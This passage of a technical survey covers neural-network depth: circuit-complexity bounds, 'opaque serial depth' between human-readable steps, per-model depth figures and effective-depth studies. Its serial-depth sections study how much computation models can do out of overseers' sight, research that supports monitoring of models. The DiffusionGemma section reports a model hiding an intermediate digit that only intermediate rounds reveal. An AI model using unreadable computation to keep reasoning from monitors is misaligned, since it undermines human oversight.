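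Stronger lower bounds exist for restricted weights. With whole-number weights, no network can compute the maximum of n numbers in fewer hidden layers than the tournament. *On the Expressiveness of Rational ReLU Neural Networks With Bounded Depth* (Averkov, Hojny and Merkert, 2025) proves that if every weight is a finite decimal, such as 0.25 but not ⅓, the maximum needs at least log₃ n hidden layers, rounded up. Computers store weights as binary fractions, which are all finite decimals, so this bound applies to an actual network if its arithmetic is otherwise exact.

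The maximum of ten numbers therefore has several depths. Computing it exactly takes four rounds of two-input gates, three hidden layers if the weights are finite decimals, or two if the weights can be any fractions. If the inputs are bounded and a tiny error is acceptable, one hidden layer with enough units will do. This makes exact depth a poor guide to practice, since no one would notice the rounding error that separates two hidden layers from three.

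### Transformers and threshold circuits

A transformer uses the same weights for short and long texts, so theorists ask how its depth must grow with the number of tokens, n. They compare transformers with circuits whose depth stays fixed as n grows and whose size grows polynomially. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes two classes of such circuits. AC⁰ circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of inputs. TC⁰ adds majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. TC⁰ is provably larger, because no AC⁰ circuit can compute majority.

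Transformers with a fixed number of layers stay within these classes. An attention layer takes a weighted average over earlier positions, and majority gates can do the sums and division in a number of steps that doesn't depend on n. The small networks between attention layers also take a fixed number of steps, so L layers take a constant times L steps. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that this remains true for a transformer with polynomially many extra tokens and polynomial width. The class is AC⁰ if the model stores each number to a constant number of digits, since it then can't count without limit, and TC⁰ if the number of digits grows with n. The depth is constant only because of the choice of gates, since with two-input gates each sum over n positions would take log₂ n rounds.

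These upper limits are proved, but which functions lie outside them is mostly conjecture, because theorists can prove very little about threshold circuits. The gates in these circuits compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a set value, and majority is the case with equal weights. Nobody has shown that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of functions that circuits of two-input gates compute in logarithmic depth. *Every Layer Counts* (2026) points out that we don't even know whether polynomial-size threshold circuits of any greater fixed depth can compute more functions than those of depth three.

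The same gap limits theorems about ReLU networks. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving some well-behaved function can't be approximated by any polynomial-size ReLU network of fixed depth k ≥ 4 would also prove limits on threshold circuits of depth k − 2 that theorists have long failed to establish. *Every Layer Counts* reports an exponential depth hierarchy for ReLU networks, but notes that a version for sufficiently regular functions would resolve these open problems. The lack of proofs that ordinary, smooth functions need many layers is therefore only weak evidence that a few layers are enough.

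### What logarithmic depth adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, studied transformers that repeat a block of layers about log₂ n times on an input of length n, with the same weights for every n. They proved that such a model can handle two tasks that are probably beyond any fixed number of layers.

One task is recognising regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise in one pass. Tracking five cups as someone shuffles them is an example. Two consecutive shuffles combine into one, so a model can combine neighbouring shuffles in parallel, reducing 1,024 shuffles to 512, then 256, and to one after ten rounds. The other task is deciding whether a graph has a path from one vertex to another. A path of at most eight edges exists exactly when some midpoint splits it into two paths of at most four edges, so each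 round doubles the path length the model can detect.

Logarithmic depth is provably enough for these tasks. The claim that a fixed number of layers is too few rests on conjectures, chiefly that TC⁰ doesn't contain all of NC¹. If it does, a constant-depth method might exist for both tasks. A further conjecture, that some problems solvable in polynomial time can't be solved efficiently in parallel, implies that even logarithmic depth isn't enough to evaluate an arbitrary circuit.

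The results also apply to ordinary models on inputs of limited length. Merrill and Sabharwal show that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for strings of length n, so 32 layers cover 64 symbols and 80 layers cover 262,144. (Their introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding up.) For graphs with n vertices the formula is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉, so 32 layers cover 128 vertices and 80 layers cover 2.1 billion. They call the limits at 80 layers practically unbounded, but the graph construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space. That is about two million tokens for 128 vertices and 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion, so depth would stop being the constraint long before graphs reached that size.

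To see whether training finds such solutions, they trained transformers to give the combined shuffle at every position in sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles of five objects. They recorded the furthest position at which accuracy was at least 95%, keeping the best of several runs. With the width fixed at 512, reaching twice as far took about 4.8 more layers. The fitted line runs from roughly 23 positions with 6 layers to 313 with 24. With the depth fixed at 6, doubling the width added only about seven positions. Both patterns agree with the theory, and 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the 4 in their formula.

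### A hierarchy that needs no conjecture

Two earlier proofs that more layers make a transformer more powerful share the weakness that the weights can change with the length of the input. Sanford and colleagues (2024) showed that following a chain of k look-ups takes a number of layers proportional to log k, assuming a conjecture about parallel computing. Chen and colleagues (2025) proved, without relying on a conjecture, that composing k + 1 functions in sequence requires an impractically large width with k layers but only a modest width with k + 1.

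Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, avoided both problems by studying a narrower model, a transformer that rounds numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. They proved that it is equivalent to C-RASP, a small programming language whose main operation counts the earlier positions that meet some condition. For example, a program can check that brackets match by testing that the totals of opening and closing brackets are equal, and that the number of positions where more brackets have been closed than opened is zero. The second test nests one count inside another, and k levels of nesting correspond exactly to k layers.

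The separating task is to recognise strings with exactly k alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a. The string aabbba, for example, has three. For k of two or more, the smallest number of layers that can do this is k. The proof fixes the beginning and end of the string so that the innermost comparisons give the same result at every position in between, which removes one level of nesting. Once only one level of counting is left, the program can use only the total number of each letter, not the order of the letters, so it must treat two strings with the same totals alike, even though one has two more blocks than the other. A similar theorem with different strings covers models with common position encodings.

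Yang and colleagues then trained transformers with one to ten layers on strings of 201 to 250 letters and tested them on strings of up to 400. The models had to predict which symbols could come next, a slightly easier task that in theory requires k − 2 layers for k blocks. The researchers counted a string as correct only if the model was right at every position.

| Blocks | Layers required | Accuracy with one layer fewer | Accuracy with the required layers |
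|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| 6 | 4 | 37% | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 75% | 95% |
| 10 | 8 | 77% | 96% |
| 12 | 10 | 27% | 62% |

The theorem rules out a five-layer model that is right on strings of every length, but it allows one that is right on most strings of a few hundred letters, so the 75% for eight blocks is consistent with it. The 62% for twelve blocks is a failure of training, since ten layers are enough to represent the answer.

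## Serial depth between readable steps

A language model that writes out its reasoning can keep computing for thousands of tokens, and people can read each one. Counting its layers is an imprecise way to measure how much it can compute between one token and the next, because there is no agreed rule for what a layer is. A normalisation step, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, could count as its own layer or as part of another. An attention layer performs more sequential steps than a single set of weighted sums, yet each would count as one layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid these choices by measuring the circuit depth of the stretches of computation between readable points. They call this measure opaque serial depth.

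### Marking the readable nodes

They treat a model's whole run as one large circuit. Each forward pass is a copy of the network, and its inputs include the tokens that earlier passes produced. The person doing the measuring then marks some nodes of this circuit as readable. For a readable node u, let f_θᵘ be the function that computes u from the readable nodes that come just before it. Then

opaque serial depth = max over readable nodes u of Depth(f_θᵘ)

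Depth here means the minimum depth from the previous section, with the same polynomial limit on circuit size. In an ordinary transformer every token is readable, so the longest unreadable stretch of computation is a single forward pass, no matter how long the chain of thought is.

The algorithm measures the circuit formed by the network's own operations. From each readable node, it follows every path to the next readable node and counts the steps along the way. An operation on one or two numbers counts as one step, a sum of n numbers counts as ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, and rearranging numbers counts as none. The largest total is an upper bound on the opaque serial depth.

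The bound of nine steps for the small network in the previous section, which has one input and four ReLU units in each hidden layer, breaks down like this:

| Part | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

If the network ran three times, with each output fed into the next run, the bound would be 27 if the intermediate outputs were unreadable and still 9 if they were readable.

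Strictly, however, the network's depth is one, far below the bound of nine. The rules allow any piecewise smooth function of one number as a single gate, and a ReLU network with one input computes such a function. Telgarsky's sawtooth would also have depth one for this reason. Language models have many inputs, so this shortcut isn't available for them, but nobody knows how far their bounds are above the minimum.

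### The Gemma 3 figures

Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of Google models with published weights. The smallest, Gemma 3 1B, has 26 layers in the usual sense, each made of an attention part and a feed-forward part. In 22 of them, attention looks back over at most 512 tokens. One such layer takes 169 steps:

| Part of the layer | Steps |
|---|---|
| Four normalisations, 17 each | 68 |
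| Attention | 71 |
| Feed-forward network | 28 |
| Two residual additions | 2 |

Normalisation, which people usually ignore when counting layers, makes up 40% of the total, and attention contains another 14 normalisation steps. The other four layers attend to the whole text of T tokens and take 151 + 2 log₂ T steps each. Turning tokens into numbers at the start takes 19 steps and producing scores for the next token takes 29, so the full bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T steps, or 4,490 at the maximum length of about 32,000 tokens.

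The group also published a tool that computes a bound from a model's code in seconds. Its figures are about 28% higher because it uses the operations as written, without savings such as adding a bias within an existing sum.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound from the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
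| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The hand-made bounds are between 173 and 188 steps per layer, so within this family they rank the models in the same order as layer count does. Doubling the text length adds only 8 steps to the smallest model's bound and 20 to the largest's.

All these figures are limits on what the architecture permits. The tool doesn't need trained weights, so it gives the same bound for a trained model, a network with random weights, and a model that passes its input almost unchanged through half its layers. Measuring how much of the available depth a trained model uses requires experiments on the model itself.

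Comparing bounds for two models also takes care. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer holds many small networks and sends each token through only a few of them, are probably shallower than ordinary dense models. Their tool gave a bound of 4,096 steps for a mixture-of-experts design with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for any one token, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But the mixture-of-experts design has only 28 layers, while Gemma 3 12B has 48. With 48 layers and the same number of steps per layer, the design's bound would be about 7,000. They also used texts of 512 tokens for one model and 128,000 for the other, although by their own formula for Gemma 3 12B that difference accounts for only 128 steps.

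Later figures from the same tool show the opposite. Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture of experts with about 4 billion active parameters, gets 21,235, while the dense Gemma 4 31B gets 13,750. Experts run in parallel, so adding more needn't add much depth, but neither comparison separates their effect from that of the rest of the design.

### How the bound grows

The measure differs much more between kinds of architecture than between models of the same kind. In a transformer, an unreadable path can pass through the layers only once before it ends in a token. A recurrent network carries an internal state from each token to the next, so an unreadable path can also run through the whole text. In continuous latent reasoning, used by Meta's research model COCONUT, the model feeds its final internal state back into the first layer instead of writing a token, so the path can pass through all the layers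 again at every step.

The table gives the growth rates, with example values for L = 50 and D = 4,096. The values omit constant factors, so they are meaningful only in comparison with each other. For latent reasoning, all T tokens are reasoning steps.

| Architecture | Growth of the bound | T = 1,024 | T = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | L (log T + log D) | 1,100 | 1,150 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 12,888 | 25,176 |
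| Latent reasoning | L T (log T + log D) | 1,126,400 | 2,355,200 |

If a model can also store unreadable internal states and reuse them in later conversations, the serial depth between readable steps has no bound in terms of L, T and D.

The recurrent rate comes from following the network's operations in the order it runs them, but some recurrent functions have shallower circuits. Mamba, a recurrent language model, normally updates its state one token at a time. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the same outputs can be computed in parallel with only logarithmic extra depth, by combining neighbouring updates much as neighbouring shuffles of cups combine into one. Because depth is a property of the function, Mamba counts as only moderately deeper than a transformer even when it runs one token at a time.

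### DiffusionGemma: 1.1 times or 28.6 times

DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind adapted from Gemma 4 26B A4B, fills a canvas of 256 positions with random tokens and then revises them all together in up to 48 rounds. Each round passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the model's candidate tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Anyone can read the tokens, but it is debatable whether the blends are readable.

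Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated the bound both ways, for texts of 256,000 tokens.

| Model and assumption | Upper bound | Relative to Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, readable between rounds | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable between rounds | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The larger figure assumes all 48 rounds, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16. If every round adds the same depth, the two DiffusionGemma figures imply about 12,400 steps per round plus a fixed 11,100 or so, probably for processing the prompt. Under the unreadable assumption, a typical run would then be 8 to 10 times as deep as the comparison model.

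To find out which assumption fits better, Engels and colleagues kept only the candidates in each blend with a probability above 3% and replaced the rest with uninformative values. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests stayed the same, so a few tokens per position carry enough information for those tests. They then examined these tokens in replies to 800 real user prompts. Even in the first rounds, more than 85% of the tokens matched or resembled the final token at that position or a nearby one, which means most of the blends were guesses at the coming text.

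This is good evidence for the lower figure, though Engels and colleagues say the argument isn't conclusive. A token can be a readable word and still stand for something else in the model's computation, and up to 15% of the early tokens fitted none of their categories.

The lower figure also applies only if someone reads the intermediate rounds. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the following terms, and then replaced it with "Gold". Someone who saw only the finished text would miss this step, which the calculation needed. For that reader, the longest stretch of computation with nothing to read is closer to the larger figure.

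### Deciding readability before training

Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not define a readable node exactly, but they suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the computation from the node alone, or looking at how training shaped the node. A node trained to imitate human writing, with little pressure towards anything else, probably means what it appears to mean. They accept that this leaves a good deal to judgement.

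Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turn the approach based on training into a rule that one can apply before training starts. A node counts as natural-language-rooted if it meets three conditions:

1. The model first learned to produce human-understandable material at that node, which can include code or images as well as text.
2. The node's outputs are still limited to tokens that got their meaning from that initial training, apart from a few with fixed meanings, such as an end-of-text marker.
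3. Nobody has changed the model so that it treats those tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its internal states.

They consider one consequence of these conditions important enough to state separately: training must not pass gradients, the signals used to adjust each number, back through the node from later computation. They call the longest path that avoids natural-language-rooted nodes the NLS depth.

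The two papers agree on ordinary chains of thought and disagree on several other cases.

| Intermediate step | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written reasoning | readable | readable |
| Written reasoning that has become garbled in training | depends on tests | readable |
| Text diffusion that passes on tokens only | readable | readable |
| Weighted blends of tokens | readable | unreadable |
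| Internal states, as in COCONUT | probably unreadable | unreadable |

A model that reasons for 1,000 steps in blends of tokens therefore has the depth of one pass by the first standard and of 1,000 passes by the second. Sheffield and colleagues also class DiffusionGemma as deep, because its blends never had a clear meaning in human language. They know of evidence that researchers can often interpret these blends, but they don't expect interpretation methods to replace readable text, especially in larger models.

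NLS depth counts garbled text as readable because developers need a figure for comparing architectures before training, and whether a model's text stays legible depends on how training goes. A low NLS depth therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the text.

### A different set of gates

Sheffield and colleagues also change the definition of a circuit. A gate can be any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one, and a circuit can have at most 10²⁶ gates. This limit can be applied to a single network, unlike a polynomial limit. The circuit may round differently from the model or add numbers in a different order, as long as this doesn't materially change its behaviour.

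With these gates they bound the serial depth of Gemma 3 1B at 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues found. Both calculations treat the same tokens as readable. Part of the difference comes from the gates. A single gate can now multiply two inputs by their weights, add the products and apply a ReLU, and two of Gemma's 16-bit numbers fit into one 32-bit value. Some of the difference also reflects how hard each group looked for a shallow circuit, because the new calculation runs most normalisations in parallel with other work, which the older gates would have allowed too.

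For a standard transformer, with layers of width d and a text of S tokens, they give an approximation:

NLS depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

For Gemma 3 1B this is 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, very close to the detailed count.

Across models with published weights, NLS depth closely follows the number of layers, and no model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Depth grows roughly as the active parameter count to the power 0.26, so doubling the active parameters adds about 20%. Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double only every three to four years if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. A switch to latent reasoning could multiply depth by hundreds or thousands at once.

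Two models don't fit the pattern. Kimi-K3 is deep for its number of layers because it uses a form of recurrent attention, and Sheffield and colleagues think its higher value reflects something real. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is deep mainly because each of its 61 layers runs two iterative normalisation procedures of 100 steps each, 12,200 steps in all. Each procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't do any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition, because depth counts a step the same way whether it involves 16 numbers or a billion. They suggest that a better measure might weight paths by the amount of computation on them.

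They also considered other definitions. One would treat any point where only a few bits pass through as readable. This needs no judgement about training, but it would count reasoning in invented symbols that nobody understands as readable. Another would require that a model perform equally well after someone rewords its reasoning, which comes closer to testing whether the model relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. But nobody can run that test before the model exists. Nor can anyone directly measure what a model can do without writing anything down until it exists, and the result also depends on how researchers get the model to try. Sheffield and colleagues recommend such measurements alongside depth.

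### OpenAI's factor of two

The best-known claim about the depth of current models comes from a post on X by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on a Wednesday in early September 2026 (TNW, 2026). He wrote that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's present frontier models, including the new GPT-6 Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (post reproduced by Raschka). He was responding to a report in The Information that Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends its internal state through the same layers several times before producing a token (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*).

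The post doesn't define depth, and OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so nobody outside OpenAI can quantify the claim. The post neither confirms nor rules out looping, and as Raschka notes, Astra could just have more ordinary layers. The claim can be informative only once several things are settled.

The claim has to concern a single forward pass. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning has a graph 10,000 passes deep over the whole reply, so a factor of two would be meaningless at that scale. Repeated layers must count each time they run. Raschka describes a small model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, that runs 22 layers twice, so its depth is 44 layers even though it stores weights for only 22. If the number of loops varies from token to token, the claim should specify whether it uses the maximum or the average.

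The depth of both models also needs to be counted by the same method. The three bounds for Gemma 3 1B are 1,954, 4,490 and 5,728, and the largest is 2.9 times the smallest, so a change of method could create or hide a factor of two. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculating both in the same way and with equal effort. Pachocki's statement has this form, except that his reference model is also secret. The choice between layers and gates as the unit matters less for standard transformers. By the approximation above, going from 8,000 to a million tokens at a width of 8,192 adds less than a tenth to the depth of each layer. The choice could change the answer for designs like DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

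Even a careful count of the depth of one pass would miss unreadable paths that continue into the next pass. Raschka also discusses the full-bandwidth transformer, a 2026 research design that gives each pass the previous pass's final internal state as well as the new token. In this design, every pass could be as shallow as GPT-4's while the longest unreadable path ran through the entire reply. The reports on Astra describe loops within a pass rather than links between passes, but the post's wording is consistent with both. "Opaque serial depth within a factor of two" would be a stronger claim because it would rule out such links, provided that OpenAI also said which nodes it treats as readable.

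The choice of GPT-4 for comparison also matters, because it dates from March 2023 and later OpenAI models may have been shallower. If GPT-4 had a depth of 100 units, its successor 70 and Astra 190, the statement would be true, but Astra would still be 2.7 times as deep as the model before it. Sheffield and colleagues think such a two- or threefold increase is possible, though they have no direct evidence of one.

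Four days after the post, Pachocki (2026) reported in *An Alien Mind* that better initial training is making models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. He gave no definition or figure for depth, and a network can improve in this way without getting deeper if its trained weights make better use of the steps it already has.

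## How much of its depth a trained model uses

A trained model may use only some of the sequential steps that its architecture permits. Its effective depth is the number of layers that build new results on the results of earlier layers. Researchers estimate it by comparing the sizes of internal signals, switching layers off, or reading predictions from middle layers.

These methods rely on residual connections, through which every layer adds to a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. If hₗ is the stream that enters layer l, and the layer's attention and feed-forward parts add aₗ and mₗ, then

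hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ

The sum aₗ + mₗ is the layer's contribution. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

### Layer contributions and layer skipping

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 80 layers, and ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. They first compared the length of each layer's contribution with the length of the stream that enters the layer:

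relative contribution = ‖aₗ + mₗ‖ / ‖hₗ‖

This ratio tends to fall in later layers even if every layer contributes equally, because the stream keeps growing. If the contributions were equally long and at right angles to one another, the ratio would decline gradually, to about 0.16 after 40 layers and 0.11 after 80. In Llama, the ratio stays relatively high through the first half, drops sharply near the middle, and rises again only in the last few layers, so growth of the stream alone doesn't explain the drop.

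The contributions change direction at about the same place. Through most of the first half of the layers, they point partly against the residual stream, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features. After the middle, they point partly along it, which suggests that the layers are strengthening features already there. The researchers caution that a layer could also write a new feature that this measure would not detect.

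Layer skipping tests whether one layer depends on another. The researchers ran a prompt normally and recorded the contribution cₗ of every layer. They then ran it again without layer s, passing the stream straight to the next layer, and recorded the new contributions c′ₗ. For each later layer they computed

change = ‖cₗ − c′ₗ‖ / ‖cₗ‖

A change of 0 means that layer l adds the same thing with or without layer s. They kept the largest value over all tokens and prompts so that a layer needed for only a few computations would still show up.

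Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly affected what later layers computed, while skipping one in the second half affected them only weakly. The second-half layers mattered just as much for the model's predictions, but they mostly did not build on one another.

Another version of the test skipped a layer only for tokens up to some point in the text and measured the effect only on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model made almost no difference, except for a few layers near the top. So the first half produces results that later tokens reuse, and the second half mostly finishes the prediction for the current token.

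A technique called the logit lens gave a consistent result. It applies the model's final output step to the stream at an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. In Llama, these early predictions begin to approach the final one at about the layer where the contributions shrink.

The 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 behave the same way, and Alibaba's smaller Qwen 3 models show a weaker form of the pattern. Qwen 3 32B is an exception because it uses all its layers, and its early layers contribute less than its late ones. The early layers seem to gather information separately until about layer 40 of 64, where a single layer passes most of it on to later tokens. An underused second half is therefore common in these models, but the transformer design does not require it.

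### Harder problems and deeper models

A model that solves a problem by combining partial results needs later layers for later steps. Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

d = Σ l · eₗ / Σ eₗ

Here eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens. If four layers have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10 = 2, and if the order is reversed, it is 3. The researchers computed the score for competition maths problems at several difficulty levels and for factual questions that need different numbers of steps, using 20 examples at each level. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of steps. But it leaves out what a layer does for the token it is processing, so it could miss extra depth at the last position before an answer.

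Another experiment tested whether a deeper model does anything that a shallower one doesn't, by comparing Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For each of the 1,344 pairs of layers, the researchers trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller model's. If the larger model used its 20 extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of its layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the smaller one. Instead, the best matches were between layers at the same relative position, so layer 14 of the smaller model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the larger one.

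Csordás and colleagues conclude that deeper models spread similar computation over more layers and take smaller steps. They acknowledge that the linear maps support this for only one pair of models. They also measured the maps' prediction error relative to the whole stream, so a new result that takes up a small part of the stream would hardly affect the error and could go unnoticed.

Deeper models do perform better. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted scores across 132 models on a public leaderboard, even after controlling for width. They suggest that the extra layers allow finer adjustments to the output, which would fit with the diminishing returns from adding more layers.

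### Three estimates for the same model

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned some of these measurements into numbers. They defined effective depth in three ways:

- the layer where the average contribution switches from pointing against the stream to pointing along it
- the layer where the KL divergence between the logit lens prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum
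- the first layer where the five likeliest tokens by the logit lens overlap with the final five by more than 0.3

The table gives their results on GSM8K for four Qwen 2.5 models trained to follow instructions. The percentages are shares of all layers, and the layer numbers start from zero.

| Model | Layers | Direction of contributions | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 20 (75%) | 22 (82%) | 23 (86%) |
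| 7B | 28 | 20 (75%) | 25 (93%) | 26 (96%) |
| 14B | 48 | 32 (69%) | 41 (88%) | 45 (96%) |
| 32B | 64 | 46 (73%) | 58 (92%) | 60 (95%) |

The share of depth used stays roughly constant under the first definition as the models get deeper, which is the main finding of Hu and colleagues. It rises slightly with model size under the other two. The definitions differ more on how much depth goes unused. In these four models, 25% to 31% of the layers come after the switch in direction, but only 4% to 14% come after the top-five overlap passes its threshold. Whether a model "wastes" a quarter of its layers therefore depends on the definition.

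Hu and colleagues also tested models that had learned to write long chains of thought by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On competition problems from AIME 2024, the direction of contributions gave layer 30 for both the 14B base model and its reasoning version, and layer 46 for both 32B models. On GSM8K, it gave layer 42 for the 32B reasoning model and layer 46 for its base model. They conclude that the reasoning models reason better because they write more, not because each forward pass uses more depth. They tested only models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, so the result may not hold for models that learn to reason by other methods.

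Harder tasks didn't consistently raise effective depth either. When it was measured by the direction of contributions, five of the six 14B and 32B models had values three to five layers higher on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding. But only one of the six had a higher value on the AIME problems than on GSM8K, although the AIME problems are much harder. The gap between GSM8K and HellaSwag therefore seems to reflect the difference between maths and ordinary text more than a difference in difficulty. For the 32B models, the KL definition gave slightly lower values on the maths tasks than on HellaSwag.

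Hu and colleagues say that their measures are somewhat unstable. One 1.5B reasoning model has an effective depth of 1 on GSM8K by the KL definition, but 20 and 24 on the other two tasks.

### An effective depth of less than two

The same term has another definition that gives far smaller numbers. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured how similar the residual streams at different layers are, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 10,000 passages of text. Their formula simplifies to

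D_eff = 1 / (average similarity over all pairs of layers)

where the average includes each layer's similarity of 1 with itself. If all layers had identical streams, D_eff would be 1. If the streams had nothing in common, it would equal the number of layers.

A residual network can't come close to that maximum by adding unrelated contributions. Suppose every layer adds an equally large contribution, unrelated to the others. The stream at layer 20 then contains everything in the stream at layer 10 plus as much again, so the similarity between them is 10/20. In a three-layer network, the similarity is 1/2 between layers 1 and 2, 2/3 between layers 2 and 3, and 1/3 between layers 1 and 3. The average over all nine ordered pairs, including each layer paired with itself, is 2/3, so D_eff is 1.5. With L layers, D_eff is 2L/(L + 1), which is always less than two.

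Gahtan and colleagues found values below this reference in fifteen of sixteen language models. The models with at least 7 billion parameters had values between 1.15 and 2.30, although they have 32 to 64 layers. Even contributions with no overlap at all would give a value below two, so the researchers reject the literal interpretation that a 64-layer model needs only one or two layers. They attribute most of the remaining gap to contributions that resemble one another. Their measure also ignores rotations, so it would treat a layer that only rotates the stream as changing nothing.

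### Depth that varies with the problem

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) found some evidence in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* that models do use more layers on harder problems. They thought that earlier tests had defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens, so they used short family stories with single-token answers, which the model has to work out within one forward pass. In one story, Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model must complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". That takes two relations, and the longest stories in the main test took ten.

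In several of the larger models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the logit lens showed the correct answer several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Smaller models showed little difference and did poorly on the task. Curth and colleagues also changed one relation in a story, then restored the original internal state at a single token and layer to see whether the original answer returned. With longer stories, information about the relation began to spread to other tokens at an earlier layer, which left more layers for combining it. Curth and colleagues describe the evidence as limited for models without special training on the task.

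The logit lens isn't a reliable guide to what a model will answer. The top choice of Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, was right for up to half of the ten-relation stories at intermediate layers but for only 10% at the last layer, where it was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues think the drop is partly because the model is meant for a different prompt format.

Training on the task made the effect clearer. After training that adjusted all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, accuracy rose at later layers for longer stories than for shorter ones. But these models did worse on stories longer than those in training and lost their general language ability. Models trained by a restricted method that adjusted only the attention parts kept that ability and handled longer stories. Their answers emerged at about the same layer whatever the story's length, although they also used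 more layers to combine information from longer stories.

Csordás and colleagues had similar results with small models trained from scratch on arithmetic. These models all used more depth for later steps of a calculation, whereas further training on arithmetic barely changed how a Llama model used its depth. Yang and colleagues' experiments on alternating blocks of letters also show that training can produce transformers that need nearly all their layers. A fixed effective depth may therefore come from learning to predict all kinds of text at once, rather than from the architecture. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) partly tests this idea, because protein sequences are very different from ordinary text. It still found that a subset of layers in protein models did most of the useful computation, while the others mainly refined it.

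Within one answer, the model's predictions for some tokens take more layers to settle than others. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls a token "deep-thinking" if its logit lens prediction doesn't come close to the final one until roughly the last 15% of layers, which is layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model. Predictions for words such as "and" often settle early, while the prediction for the result after an equals sign tends to settle late.

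They sampled 25 answers per question from eight model variants on four maths and science tests, sorted the answers into five groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens, and compared the groups' accuracy. The correlation between that share and accuracy averaged 0.687, compared with 0.605 for the best measure of the model's confidence. Longer answers tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.594. Each correlation rests on only five groups, and 2 of the 32 for deep-thinking tokens were negative. More importantly, a prediction that settles late shows only that late layers changed it. The change may have been a shift between close candidates, which needn't involve any new chain of steps.

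### Two steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Averages over many tokens can't show whether a model worked out a particular answer in steps. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies single prompts given to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of them is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have found Texas first and then its capital, or memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin.

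To find out, they trained a more interpretable substitute for the model's feed-forward layers. It has 30 million features, many of which are each active for a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For each prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns and added terms to correct the substitute's errors. They then traced how strongly each feature raised or lowered the activity of others, removed the weak connections, and grouped related features by hand. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer.

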